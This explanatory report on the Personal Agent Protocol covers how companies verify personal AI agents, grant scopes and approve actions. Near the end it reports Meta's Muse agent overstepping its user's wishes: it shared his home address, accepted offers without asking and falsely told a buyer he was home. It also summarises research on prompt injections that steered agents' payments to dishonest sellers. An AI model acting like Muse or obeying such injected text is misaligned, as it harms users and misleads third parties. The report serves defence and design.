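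Draft 0.1 made an exception for MCP, probably because existing MCP software expects bearer tokens. According to Charles, the token for an MCP connection needs no proof but works only at that server's address. A thief who copies it can use it there until it expires, but not with Manzanita's other APIs.

Proof of possession doesn't establish identity either, as Ping Identity's developer guide *Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) in the AuthPlayground* explains. The proof shows that the caller holds the key that belongs to the token, but Atlas's published metadata and signed statements are needed to show that the caller is Atlas.

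### Known agents and honest agents

A valid signature shows Manzanita only that a request came from a particular service, or at least from someone with its key. It doesn't show that the service is honest, because a fraudster can quickly register a domain, publish a set of keys and sign every request correctly.

In a signed-out session, Manzanita also has to trust the service's claim that there is a user. A company that collects prices could call its scraper a personal agent and open thousands of sessions for people who don't exist. Manzanita can't detect this from the signatures, but it can see that all the sessions come from one service, and it can limit them or refuse that service altogether.

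How much this deters abuse depends on what the service has to lose. If thousands of shops blocked Muse by name, Meta's agent would be much less useful, but a blocked fraudster can buy another domain for a few dollars. Companies therefore have good reason to prefer agents from firms they already know. This weakens one of the best arguments for a common standard, that it spares small agent makers from negotiating with every shop. A small maker's signature is as valid as Meta's, but a shop that has never heard of the maker may still turn its agent away.

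## What the user permits and approves

After a company admits a personal agent, the user still has to decide what the agent may do there. In an airline example from *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, the traveller might let the agent see an itinerary but not change it, and the airline might require the traveller's approval before selling a ticket.

Signing in, granting a lasting permission, approving one action and revoking access are different things. Suppose Atlas's user has a ticket home on Friday and would rather fly on Saturday.

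On Monday the user signs in on the airline's page, which lists the permissions Atlas has requested. The user changes their mind and closes the page without approving them. The airline knows who the user is, but Atlas has no permission to do anything with the account.

On Tuesday the user signs in again and lets Atlas see and change their bookings. This permission lasts, but the user hasn't agreed to any particular flight. If the airline requires approval for each change, Atlas can't move the ticket yet.

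On Wednesday, Atlas finds a seat on a Saturday flight at 11:40 for a $60 fee, and the user approves the change. The approval covers that flight at that price. Atlas keeps its lasting permission but needs a new approval for any other change.

On Thursday the user revokes Atlas's access. Atlas can't see or change bookings any more, but the ticket stays changed and the airline keeps the $60.

An agent can also reach personal information without signing in to an account. At Turkish Airlines, one of the first companies to use Poppy, an agent can open a booking with the booking number and the traveller's surname. Those two details work like a password for one trip, and boarding passes often show both.

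### Signing in on the company's page

In direct sign-in, the user gives the password only to the company. The procedure is the usual one for OAuth:

1. Atlas opens the airline's sign-in page in the user's browser and tells the airline which scopes it wants.
2. The user enters the password there, along with any one-time code the airline asks for.
3. The page shows the scopes, and the user chooses which to grant.
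4. The airline sends the browser back to an address that belongs to Atlas, with a short-lived code attached.
5. Atlas's service sends this code to the airline's sign-in server, proves that it is Atlas, and receives an account token.

The last two steps keep the account token out of the browser, where other software might copy it. Someone who copies the short-lived code can't exchange it without Atlas's private key.

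This protects the password only if the user types it into a browser that the agent doesn't control. If a user signed in through Muse's cloud browser, the password would pass through Meta's systems even though the page belonged to the airline. Charles lists a "browser handoff" among the parts that developers of real agents must add to his company's software kits. The handoff presumably means opening the page in the user's own browser.

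### Signing in on another device

Some agents run where typing a password is awkward, such as on a smart speaker or in a car. Charles's kits for draft 0.1 therefore include device sign-in. In the usual OAuth version, Atlas gets a short code from the airline and reads it out with a web address. The user opens the address on a phone, signs in, enters the code and chooses the scopes, so again only the airline receives the password. Meanwhile, Atlas checks the airline's server every few seconds and receives its account token once the user has finished.

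A known weakness of this method is that a code doesn't show who requested it. A fraudster can start a sign-in from their own Atlas account and send the code to another traveller, with a message saying the airline needs to confirm their booking. The traveller opens the airline's real page, sees the familiar name Atlas and signs in. The fraudster's Atlas then has access to the traveller's account. A short expiry time makes this harder, as does a clear warning on the page never to enter a code that came in a message.

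### Giving the password to the agent's service

In mediated sign-in, the user doesn't visit the company's page at all:

1. The airline says which credentials it needs, such as an email address and password.
2. Atlas's service asks the user for them, or takes them from its own store if the user has saved them there.
3. The service sends them to the airline's sign-in server.
4. The server checks them and returns an account token.

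The password passes through Atlas's service on its way to the airline, and the service may keep a copy.

This can help when a company's sign-in page works only inside its own phone app, or when the company has no customer accounts in the usual sense. A parcel firm, for example, might identify people by tracking number and postcode, and building a full OAuth page for that would be a lot of work. It can also help when the user is asleep and the agent needs to sign in.

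Mediated sign-in also improves on what agents do without Poppy. The company knows which service is calling and gives it a token with limited scopes instead of access to the whole account. It can revoke that token without locking the user out.

But the password has no scopes. Suppose the airline gives Atlas a token that can only view bookings. If Atlas's service has kept the user's password, it can still sign in on the airline's ordinary website and cancel the flight. An honest service won't do this, but an intruder who steals its stored passwords might. Revoking the token wouldn't stop the intruder, so the user would also have to change the password.

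Mediated sign-in also makes it harder to verify which scopes the user chose, because the airline has to rely on what Atlas's service reports unless it contacts the user separately. In direct sign-in, the airline shows the choices on its own page and records the user's answer.

The company can reduce these risks. It can refuse mediated sign-in and, according to the Personal Agent Protocol website, it decides which scopes go with each type of sign-in. A bank could let an agent see balances after a mediated sign-in but require a direct one before the agent can move money. This is the most useful of the safeguards because the bank can enforce it without trusting the agent's maker. But the limits apply only to the token, so a stolen password is as dangerous as before.

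Charles's kits add two protections of their own by keeping credentials away from the language model and limiting the number of attempts at a mediated sign-in. Without the limit, criminals could test long lists of stolen passwords this way, much faster than by filling in web pages. Another developer's software may lack both protections.

A password manager can reduce the number of companies that hold the password. In October, 1Password (2026) announced a service that lets agents sign in without seeing or storing the credentials, and said it was working with Muse, Claude and others. It warned that when people hand over a password, a copy is often kept for later use. The service, which isn't part of Poppy, leaves the password with a firm that specializes in storing passwords. This is probably safer than leaving copies with several agent makers. But hiding the password doesn't limit what an agent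 can do after it signs in, so the company still needs scopes.

Mediated sign-in also works poorly with passkeys, which many companies now offer instead of passwords. A passkey is a private key on the user's device that works only with the website it belongs to. The user can't read it out to Atlas, and that restriction makes passkeys hard to steal. A company that wants its customers to use passkeys has a strong reason to offer direct sign-in and leave mediated sign-in switched off.

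### From read and write to named scopes

Every way of signing in results in a set of scopes. In draft 0.1, the user chose between read-only and write access, which poppy.md called "the whole menu for now". The scope names may have been less fixed than those two options. Charles's kits for that draft include an example shop with scopes called *orders:read* and *orders:write*, and a separate setting that marks *orders:write* as a write permission.

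With only two levels, a user who wanted Atlas to return a jacket had to let it change anything else the shop exposed to agents, perhaps including the delivery address. The shop could avoid this only by offering agents fewer functions.

Version 1.0 lets each company define its own permissions and explain them in plain words. In the specification's example, *orders:read* means "See your orders, returns, and bookings", and the description adds "Needed to track an order or find one to change". The added explanation is useful because users need to know what will stop working before they can sensibly refuse a permission.

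The *addresses* scope lets an agent see and change saved shipping addresses. According to its description, it is "Not needed to enter an address at checkout", so a user who wants Atlas to send one present to a friend can refuse it.

The same scope shows that finer permissions don't always separate reading from writing. Even if Atlas only needs to check whether the shop still has an old address, the user must also let it change the address. A thief with that permission could replace the saved address and wait for the user's next order. A more careful company would offer separate scopes for reading and changing the address, but version 1.0 leaves that decision to the company.

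Another scope in the example, *poppy:browser-sign-in*, lets the agent use the company's website while signed in, within the other permissions the user has granted.

In the hints for software, *changes* is "none" for *orders:read* but "irreversible" for *orders:write*, and both scopes are marked as involving personal data. Atlas could use these hints to decide when to ask the user again. It might look up an order without asking but check with the user before doing anything irreversible. The company writes the hints about its own permissions, so a careless company could mislead both the agent and the user.

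### Where a scope is too broad

Suppose a supermarket with a pharmacy uses *orders:read* for all purchases. To find out when the user's groceries will arrive, Atlas needs a permission that also reveals everything else the user has bought there, which could include a pregnancy test or medicine for depression.

The personal data mark is of little help because nearly every scope that involves a customer account will have it. The mark is also either true or false, so an order for antidepressants gets the same mark as an order for a jacket.

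The *changes* hint could even be misleading. It is "none" because the agent can't alter the orders, but reading them can still have an irreversible effect on the user. If Atlas's service saves the list of purchases, the user can't delete the saved list by revoking the permission.

The supermarket could create one scope for delivery times and another for the contents of orders. With only the first, Atlas would learn that a parcel is coming between four and six, but not what is inside. This works better than a special scope for health products, which would require the supermarket to decide whether vitamins, condoms or a book about cancer belong in it.

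Changes to orders raise a similar problem. In the specification's example, *orders:write* covers exchanging items, returning them and changing bookings. A user whose jacket is too small may be happy for Atlas to exchange it but not to return it for a refund, especially if it was on sale and the shop has no more at that price. An airline that used the same scope for seat changes and cancellations would create a bigger risk, because the user can easily reverse a move from 14C to 15C but may not be able to reverse the cancellation of a cheap ticket.

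If one scope covers both cancellations and seat changes, the airline has to mark it as irreversible because of the cancellations, and the user sees the same warning when Atlas is only moving them to a window seat. Separate scopes would make the warning accurate but the sign-in page longer, and a traveller faced with fifteen boxes is likely to tick them all.

Even a narrow scope describes only a kind of action. Permission to change flights doesn't specify which flight, on which day or at what price. A company could define separate scopes for changes under $50, $100 and $200, but this quickly becomes impractical. It makes more sense for the user to approve the particular change.

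### How lasting access continues and ends

Atlas needs access to the user's account before it can propose a change. The account token stays valid between visits until the user or the company revokes it, so the user doesn't have to sign in every morning.

Renewing the token doesn't change the permission the user gave. Charles's kits can also narrow the token to fewer scopes. For example, if the user has allowed Atlas to see and change bookings, the narrowed token can let it only see them. Under OAuth's rules, renewal can't add a scope the user never granted, so Atlas has to ask the user for any further access.

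Narrowing Atlas's permissions is useful even if the user trusts it. Atlas needs permission to change bookings only during the week of the trip, but permission to see them remains useful for the next trip. If the user has removed the permission to change bookings, someone who later breaks into Atlas's service can read the itinerary but can't cancel it.

Users can withdraw access through either the service or the agent. They might remove Atlas from the list of connected agents in their airline account settings. Or they might press a button in Atlas, which then sends the token to the revocation address that the airline's sign-in server publishes. The results should be the same, but the second method depends on Atlas actually sending the request, so someone who has stopped trusting the agent should go through the airline.

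The company can also revoke access itself, for example if it finds that an agent's keys have leaked or that the agent has broken its rules. A session token that the airline has already issued may work for a few more minutes, no matter who revokes access.

Access with no fixed end is convenient for someone who travels every month, but less so for the jacket's owner, who wanted to make one return and may have forgotten about Atlas by spring. A company could end access after, say, six months without a visit. Otherwise, someone who tries an agent at 20 shops has to remember all 20 permissions to withdraw them.

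### Approving one exact action

Charles's kits handle particular actions through something called the Operations extension. An operation is a proposal by the company to do one consequential thing, such as change a ticket. Each version of the proposal has its own revision, and the user approves one revision. The Saturday flight could go like this:

1. Atlas asks the airline to move the user from Friday to Saturday.
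2. The airline proposes revision 1, which is the 11:40 flight, seat 14C and a fee of $60.
3. The user approves revision 1.
4. Before Atlas can confirm, the cheapest seats sell out. The airline proposes revision 2, with the same flight and seat but a fee of $85.
5. The approval of revision 1 doesn't apply to revision 2, so Atlas asks the user again.
6. The user approves revision 2, Atlas confirms it, and the airline changes the ticket.

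The company writes the proposal because it knows the fare rules and the current price. If Atlas wrote it, the user might approve a change on terms the airline didn't offer. Tying the approval to a revision also protects the user from a company that shows a low price and raises it after the user has agreed.

The company performs the operation at most once. Suppose the airline changes the ticket, but the connection fails before Atlas gets the answer. Atlas has no record that the change went through, so it sends the confirmation again. The airline recognises the operation and doesn't charge another $85.

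An action that happens "at most once" might not happen at all. The flight might fill up after the user has approved the change, or the airline's payment system might fail, so Atlas has to check the result before telling the user they're flying on Saturday. "At most once" is the right rule for payments, since most people would rather hear that a purchase failed than pay for it twice.

Charles says that the kits implement draft 0.1 "and the Operations extension v1", so the extension had its own version number and was separate from the core. He doesn't say who wrote it, but it could have been the protocol's main developers or Datalayer. The extension's status in version 1.0 is also unclear, and Park's example of an extension in that version is the one for commerce. Some agents that support version 1.0 may therefore not be able to handle operations.

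Companies that already use Poppy have their own approval rules. At Turkish Airlines, members of the Miles&Smiles loyalty programme can have an agent look for a business-class upgrade, which they approve before paying. The airline is still working on letting people complete a purchase within the conversation.

Mercury, the banking service, lets agents check balances, sort expenses and organise receipts. Agents can also ask to send money, but Mercury says it sends the money only after the request has passed the account's approval policy. A business's policy might require a second person to approve large transfers, so the agent's user could be unable to approve one alone, whatever scopes they have granted.

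### Approval in advance

Some agents would be nearly useless if they had to ask the user to approve every action. If a storm grounds the user's flight at two in the morning, the remaining seats on other flights may be gone by the time the user wakes up and approves a new booking.

Charles describes standing permissions for such cases. The user approves each one as an operation, with limits on each of its terms. For instance, they might let Atlas rebook a cancelled flight with the same airline if the new flight arrives within 24 hours and costs at most $100 extra. Atlas can then accept a seat for $80 extra without waking the user, but it has to ask about one for $130 extra.

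A standing permission lasts, like a scope, but it can include the dates and amounts that a scope leaves out. It suits repeated tasks better than a broad write permission does. In another example from Charles's documentation, a company called Ledgerly pays invoices at Northwind Bank. A business might well want to approve routine bills in advance.

The limits on a standing permission need careful wording, because an error can repeat until somebody notices. If the $100 limit applies to each change and the user sets no total, an agent that rebooks ten times because of a bug can spend $1,000 without breaking the rule. A $100 total for the whole trip would prevent this. The user also needs to know whether the limit includes a hotel or only the flight.

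### Signed approvals and payments

An operation identifies what the user approved, but the airline may still have to trust Atlas's report that the user approved it. Atlas's signature doesn't prove this, because a faulty or dishonest service could sign a message without asking the user.

One solution is for the user to approve the operation on the airline's own site. Charles's kits include operation pages for the company's website, which would allow this. The airline then gets the user's decision directly, but the user has to leave Atlas each time.

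A signed approval would let the user stay in Atlas. Schrock (2026), in *EP Authorization Receipts*, sets out the requirements for one in a separate proposal that isn't part of Poppy. The signature covers one exact action, it comes from a key that the service handling the approval doesn't hold, and the approval works only once. For the flight, the user's phone might compute:

*approval = Sign(user's private key, H(booking, flight, seat, fee, revision))*

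*H* is again a hash function. If Atlas's service changes $85 to $850, the airline's check fails. The service can't make a new approval either, because the private key stays on the phone. The airline records that it has used the approval and rejects a second copy.

The airline also needs a reliable way to learn which key belongs to the user. If it accepted any key that Atlas's service named, a dishonest operator could create its own key and sign anything with it. The user could sign in to the airline directly and register the phone's key, but doing this at every company would be a nuisance. A common standard would help, though it still couldn't show that the user had read the fee before pressing the button.

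According to Park, signed approvals and payments tied to them were still on Poppy's roadmap on 18 November. As of 23 November, Taylor had not announced a later version of the protocol in posts on Sierra's site.

Such payments would go through only if the charge matched what the user approved. Muse's single-use cards already offer part of this protection, since a shop can't charge the same card again. But a card that is good for one $85 purchase doesn't show what the $85 was for, so if Atlas books the wrong flight at the same price, the payment still goes through. If the payment were tied to the approval, the payment company could compare the flight, the fee and the revision before releasing the money. According to poppy.md, a payment extension might also let an agent buy something without sharing the user's card details with the company.

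## Web pages, APIs and conversations with a company's agent

Once Atlas has permission to exchange a jacket, it still needs a way to ask for the exchange. A company can let it use the website, call an API, talk with the company's agent, or combine these. According to the Personal Agent Protocol website, companies should start with whatever they already have and add more over time.

### What each interface costs and what it suits

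An API suits requests that always take the same form. "Where is order 5512?" needs one number and has one correct answer, which the API can return in a fraction of a second. Many companies already run an API behind their phone app, but a company without one has to pay programmers to write, document and maintain it. Once the API is running, each extra request costs almost nothing.

A company's agent suits questions that need judgement or that nobody planned for, such as whether a customer can return a jacket after wearing it twice in the rain, or whether an airline will pay for a hotel if the next flight leaves at six in the morning. Conversation also helps when two shops' APIs expect different data for a return, because "I'd like to return this jacket" makes sense at both.

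This flexibility is expensive. The company has to connect its agent to the order system, test what it promises and keep staff available for the cases it can't handle. Each conversation also uses two language models, one on each side, which is wasteful for a simple question such as a delivery date. Sierra sells company agents, so it benefits when companies decide they need one.

The company's existing web pages cover everything else, such as a size chart, a photo of a jacket's lining or a rarely used warranty form. But agents are slow at using web pages and can fail when a shop moves a button. Kaziukėnas, the analyst cited by PPC Land, expected most websites to "just outright block" agents that browse. He thought the lasting solution would be direct connections or WebMCP, which lets a web page offer its functions to agents as tools. Poppy gives companies less reason to block browsing but doesn't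 make it faster.

Some tasks need all three. The protocol's official website gives the example of a flight delayed overnight. A personal agent might get the new departure time from the airline's API, ask the airline's agent for a hotel room and use the airline's website to pick a seat from a map.

The company decides which interface to offer for each task, and its choice may not suit the user. Neely warns that brand loyalty weakens when agents can compare offers in seconds, and a conversation gives the company another chance to sell. A gym could let agents sign people up through an API but require them to cancel through a conversation in which it makes three special offers. This would probably work less well on agents than on people, because people get tired of refusing.

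The setup work is getting easier. According to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, companies can install add-ons for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex that guide the setup in stages, and a validator checks the result.

### How permissions work on web pages

An API request carries the session token, but a browser doesn't normally send one when it opens a page. Websites recognise browsers by cookies instead. A cookie is a small piece of data that a site gives the browser, which sends it back with each later request. Poppy connects the cookie to the session:

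1. Atlas's browser opens Manzanita's website and proves which session it belongs to.
2. Manzanita checks the proof and gives the browser a cookie.
3. The browser sends the cookie each time it requests a page.
4. Manzanita uses the cookie to find the session, the user and the permissions the user granted, and then decides what to show.

Suppose the user has let Atlas browse while signed in and see orders, but not change them. Atlas can open the page for the jacket order. Manzanita can hide the "Return" button on that page, but it also has to refuse the request the button would send, because software can send that request without the button.

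Most companies designed their pages for customers who may see everything in their own account. One page might show recent orders next to saved addresses, and an agent with permission to see only the orders shouldn't receive the addresses. A large shop has many such pages, and if it forgets to check permissions on one of them, an agent could see data there that it has no permission to see. A shop that isn't confident it can check every page can let agents browse only while signed out and offer account tasks through an API, where it has far fewer requests to check.

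The separate cookie lets Manzanita tell the agent's clicks from the customer's, which shops had trouble doing with Muse and Comet. This works only if the agent uses its own browser session. An assistant like Comet's runs in the user's browser, where the user may already be signed in with an ordinary cookie that gives full access. If the assistant uses that cookie, the permissions the user chose for it have no effect.

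An ordinary cookie works for anyone who copies it, even if the session token is tied to a key. When the user revokes Atlas's access, Manzanita has to cancel the cookie too, or Atlas's browser will stay signed in.

### Conversations and handovers

In a conversation, Atlas and the company agent exchange text together with structured data. A reply from Manzanita might look like this, with field names made up for the example:

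```json
{
  "speaker": "ai",
  "text": "Both of these are warmer, and we have them in medium.",
  "data": {
    "products": [
      { "name": "Ridge Parka", "size": "M", "price_usd": 180 },
      { "name": "Summit Down", "size": "M", "price_usd": 240 }
    ]
  }
}
```

The text can explain why a parka is warmer than a rain jacket. The data gives Atlas the exact price and size, so Atlas doesn't have to work out which jacket "the cheaper one" refers to.

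The software kits that Charles describes for draft 0.1 also deal with bad connections. If Atlas sends the same message twice because it didn't get a reply, the company treats it as one message. Replies have a fixed order, and Atlas can receive them as they come or check for new ones. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) also handles conversations between agents and, according to poppy.md, overlaps somewhat with this part of Poppy.

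Both sides have to say whether a person or an AI is speaking, so the company's agent can adapt its answers. It can send Atlas forty products at once, but a person would probably prefer three. The user also learns whether an employee or a language model made a promise.

A dishonest service could still break the rule by writing "yes, go ahead" and labeling it as the user's own words, so a company shouldn't treat that label as proof of approval.

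The user can also take over and talk with the company agent directly. This makes sense when Atlas would only pass questions and answers back and forth, for example if Manzanita asks exactly where the jacket feels cold, or when the user wants to argue their own case.

An employee may take over from the company's agent. In an example on the official website, a user's internet connection keeps dropping, and the task involves the provider's website and a technician at the company. If the provider passes on the earlier conversation, the technician can see that the user has already restarted the router twice.

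An employee may not be available until morning. Push notifications are still on Poppy's roadmap, so the company cannot alert Atlas through the core protocol when the employee replies. Atlas has to keep checking, or the user may not see the answer until hours later.

### Exchanging the jacket

The jacket example on the official website begins with Atlas telling the user it will ask about a return and about something warmer.

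Here is an invented example of how the visit could continue after Atlas has found the company agent. The user exchanges the jacket instead of returning it.

| Step | The user sees | Atlas sees | Manzanita sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Atlas asks about returns and warmer jackets | A summary of the returns policy and two jackets | The policy as text and the jackets as data | An AI from Atlas's service, but no customer account |
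| 2. The user picks the Ridge Parka | A message that Manzanita needs to find the order | A request to have the user sign in | Someone who wants an exchange, but no order |
| 3. The user signs in | Manzanita's own page, with the permissions Atlas wants | A token, but no password | The customer's account and the permissions granted |
| 4. The company agent finds the order | An offer to swap the jackets at no extra cost | The order number, purchase date and terms | The full order, including the delivery address |
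| 5. The user approves the exchange | The exact terms and a button to accept them | The user's answer | Approval for this exchange |
| 6. Manzanita makes the exchange | A confirmation and a return label | The exchange number and the label | A parka to send and a jacket to expect back |

The user needs to sign in after the second step, because Manzanita can't exchange a jacket until it knows which one they bought. If Atlas had asked them to sign in at the start, they would have shared their order history before finding out whether the shop had anything warmer.

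Atlas doesn't need to see saved addresses for this, since Manzanita can send the parka to the one it already has. But Manzanita has to leave that address out of the confirmation it sends to Atlas, or Atlas will see it without permission.

### One session across interfaces

At 7:50 the user realises that the parka has to fit over a thick jumper. Atlas opens the size chart on Manzanita's website, finds that a large would fit better and changes the size through the API.

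Atlas has now used all three interfaces in one session. Manzanita can connect the signed-out question about returns with the signed-in change of size, even though the first came through a conversation and the second through an API. The user signed in only once. If an employee takes over at 7:55, the company can show them everything that happened since 7:31.

The session gives Manzanita's systems a common label for the visit, but it doesn't make them share information. The company agent might run on Sierra's platform and the shop on Shopify. Unless Manzanita connects the two, the company agent may offer to help with a medium parka when the order is already for a large.

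The user's permissions also have to apply everywhere. If the user lets Atlas see orders but not change them, Atlas shouldn't be able to change one through the API, on a web page or by asking the company agent.

The company agent is the hardest of the three to limit. It may be able to cancel any order, because it also serves customers who have full access to their accounts. If Atlas asks it to cancel an order but lacks permission, the company agent has to refuse. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more power acts for one with less. Telling the language model to check permissions isn't reliable, because a persuasive message might get it to skip the check. It is safer for the order system to check Atlas's permissions each time the company agent tries to change something.

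### Extensions

The core protocol doesn't define what a shopping cart contains or how to describe a seat on a plane. Companies and industries can add these definitions through extensions to discovery, identity, APIs or conversations. One extension suggested on the official website is interactive elements, which an airline might use to show its seat map inside a conversation.

The commerce extension, which Shopify helped write, is the main example in version 1.0. It connects Poppy to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), according to *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* (葉, 2026). Google developed UCP with Shopify and several retailers as a common format for shopping, from finding a product to after-sales service. Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP* describes tools that let an agent search for products, fill a cart, start a checkout, send the buyer to the shop to complete the purchase,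 and track the order.

Shops and agents don't all support the same functions, so UCP has each of them publish a list. When an agent makes a request, the shop compares the two lists and uses what they have in common:

*functions they can use = functions the shop supports ∩ functions the agent supports*

Suppose a shop supports checkout, delivery options, discount codes and order tracking, and Atlas supports all of these except discount codes. Atlas can still buy a jacket, choose a delivery option and track the parcel. It can't enter a discount code, so a user who has one might want to finish the purchase on the shop's website.

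UCP also has a small core with its own extensions. Shopify explains that the core checkout doesn't include shipping options, which a separate extension adds. If that extension later adds delivery windows, the core stays the same, so a shop that sells only downloads doesn't have to change anything.

This is especially useful for small shops. Shopify publishes the Poppy file for its merchants automatically, so a shop with two employees doesn't have to hire a programmer to write one. An agent's developer can also write one shopping function for many shops instead of learning each shop's format.

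Too many extensions could bring back the problem they are meant to solve. If airlines wrote three competing extensions for seat maps, a personal agent would have to support all three or do without some of the maps. It could still use the airline's website or ask the airline's agent for an aisle seat, so a missing extension would make the task slower but not necessarily impossible.

### When the company agent and the API disagree

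Suppose Manzanita offers returns through both its company agent and its API, and the user now wants to return the rain jacket for a refund. The company agent says the return is allowed because the user bought the jacket 45 days ago and has 60 days to return it. Atlas sends the return through the API, which rejects it because the jacket was in a final sale.

Under Poppy, both answers come from interfaces that Manzanita lists in its own discovery document, so neither is from a fraudster with a similar domain name. They belong to the same session and concern the same user. The company agent has to say that it is an AI. Atlas can check whether the user granted permission to return items, which can rule out one common reason for a refusal.

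But the official website gives no general rule for which answer counts, so Manzanita has to decide whether the company agent can make an exception to the final sale and what explanation the API should include with a refusal.

Always following the API when it conflicts with the company agent would be simple and often give the right result, since the API is closer to the order system and doesn't misread policies. But it would make the company agent much less useful. For example, if an employee has agreed to take the jacket back because its zip is faulty, but nobody has updated the order, the company agent's answer is correct and the API's is out of date.

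There may be no contradiction. If Atlas asked about returns before the user signed in, the company agent could only describe the general policy, because it couldn't yet look up the order and find that this jacket came from a final sale. A careful company agent would say that customers can return most jackets within 60 days, but that it needs to see the order to be sure.

The simplest way for Manzanita to avoid the problem is to offer returns through only one interface, as in the official example, where the company agent handles them. If it wants to offer returns through both the API and the company agent, it can have the agent check the order system the API uses before answering. Version 1.0 also gives companies more ways to guide agents, so Manzanita could tell agents where to go when a return fails.

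The Operations extension in Charles's kits would also help if the company agent turned its answer into a proposal for the user to approve. Atlas would treat the earlier conversation as information and the proposal as the actual offer. Manzanita would have to check the order before making the proposal, and should notice at that point that the sale was final.

Without such a proposal, Atlas shouldn't pick the answer the user prefers. It can go back to the company agent in the same conversation, report the refusal and ask for an employee. Meanwhile, it should tell the user to keep the jacket. If the user has already posted it because the company agent said yes, somebody has to pay for the postage and perhaps the refund. Neely points out that even if a protocol can define who gets access, it can't by itself determine who is responsible for a mistake.

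## What permission does not guarantee

Suppose a user asks Atlas to exchange a rain jacket for a warmer one and gives it permission to exchange and return items. Atlas misreads the request and returns the jacket for a refund. Manzanita checks the token, finds that it permits returns, and pays the money back. Every part of the protocol has worked, but the user has a refund instead of the warmer jacket they asked for.

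An action is authorised if the agent had permission to take it, and faithful if the user wanted it. The refund was authorised but not faithful. If the user asks for an exchange but has only let Atlas see orders, the exchange would be faithful, but Manzanita will refuse it because it isn't authorised.

Poppy deals with authorisation. It could hardly do more, because Manzanita can check a token but doesn't know what the user said to Atlas. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners about AI agents. Besides whether an agent was allowed to do something, the practitioners cared whether the action matched their request, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

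### Mistakes within a granted permission

In September 2026, Meta's AI agent Muse agreed to sell a keyboard on behalf of Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, without his knowledge. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report. When a buyer called Usman messaged Robb on Facebook Marketplace, Muse answered as Robb, agreed a price and sent Robb's home address in Toronto. Usman drove there with his wife and daughter and texted that he had arrived. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't there. Usman gave up after 20 minutes, and Robb himself first wrote to him a day later.

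Robb had entered his address as the pickup point. He says he never gave Muse permission to share the address with buyers, and that Muse also accepted low offers without asking him. Meta's David Singleton said that in similar complaints the company had repeatedly found that Muse was following users' direct instructions, according to IT之家's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026). *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes it as unclear whether Muse exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had.

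Robb and Meta could both be right about the address. A buyer needs to know where to collect a keyboard, so a seller's agent might reasonably share the pickup address, though Robb presumably expected to hear about the visit first. But no setting for a pickup point explains why Muse told Usman that Robb was at home. A narrower permission wouldn't have prevented that disclosure, since Muse had to send messages to do the job.

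The sale took place on Meta's own marketplace before Poppy existed. Asking Robb to approve the exact terms, as in the earlier flight example, would have helped, because he would have seen the buyer, the price and the time before his address went out. But Poppy's hints about irreversible changes wouldn't necessarily lead an agent to ask for that approval. A company will probably mark a payment as irreversible, but it may not think to mark a message, even though Robb can't take his address back from a stranger.

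### How well agents buy

Robb found out about the mistake because a man had been standing outside his building, but a user may never notice that an agent paid $20 too much for a parka.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents buy in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents bought from agents representing Mexican restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating or live music. The customer's agent had to search for businesses, ask about prices and features, and pay for one offer.

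The researchers scored each purchase like this:

*utility = value × fit − price*

*Value* is twice the average price of what the customer wants. *Fit* is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Suppose a customer wants live music and a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, so the value is $22. If the agent orders the flautas for $12 at a restaurant with a band, the customer gains $10. If the restaurant has no band, the customer loses $12.

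When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the list of results was longer. As the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

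The agents also strongly favoured whichever business made the first offer. They accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, and some models never waited for another. Bansal and colleagues found that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a restaurant in such a market would gain more from responding faster than from improving its food.

Something similar could happen if Atlas asked three shops' agents about parkas. The shop that answered first would get the sale, even though Atlas had all the permissions it needed. These models date from 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the numbers may be out of date. Atlas's maker also has a simple remedy that doesn't require a better model. Ordinary software can hold the offers until all three arrive or a deadline passes, and then let the model choose.

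### Text that manipulates an agent

A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text. In a prompt injection, someone writes text that the model mistakes for an instruction to follow. The text might be in a product description, a customer review or a message from a company's agent.

Bansal and colleagues tested this by letting some businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they hadn't won, invented happy customers or warned of food poisoning at rivals. Others included prompt injections, text disguised as system instructions telling agents which business to choose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics but was vulnerable to the more forceful injection in the restaurant market. Injections often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. The two smaller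 models were also swayed by the fake awards and reviews.

Poppy's signatures and domain checks can't stop this. They confirm that Atlas has reached the real Manzanita, but anyone can write a review on Manzanita's website.

The most realistic defence is to assume that some attacks will succeed. Google's agent payments protocol, AP2, does this. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible and every agent as a potential attacker. Permissions help because a company enforces them without relying on the agent's judgement. If Atlas only has permission to see orders, an instruction injected through a review can't make it return a jacket.

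The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides security work between model developers and agent deployers. Developers keep working on resistance to prompt injection, while deployers isolate the agent, give it only the access it needs, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs.

The limits each company sets do not stop an agent from passing one company's data to another. Suppose Atlas may read the user's orders at a pharmacy and send messages to a furniture shop. A hidden instruction on the shop's website could get Atlas to include the pharmacy orders in a message. Both companies would see only an authorised action, because the pharmacy allows Atlas to read the orders and the shop allows it to send messages. Atlas's service is the only one that handles both, so its maker has to catch the leak.

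### Whose interests the agent serves

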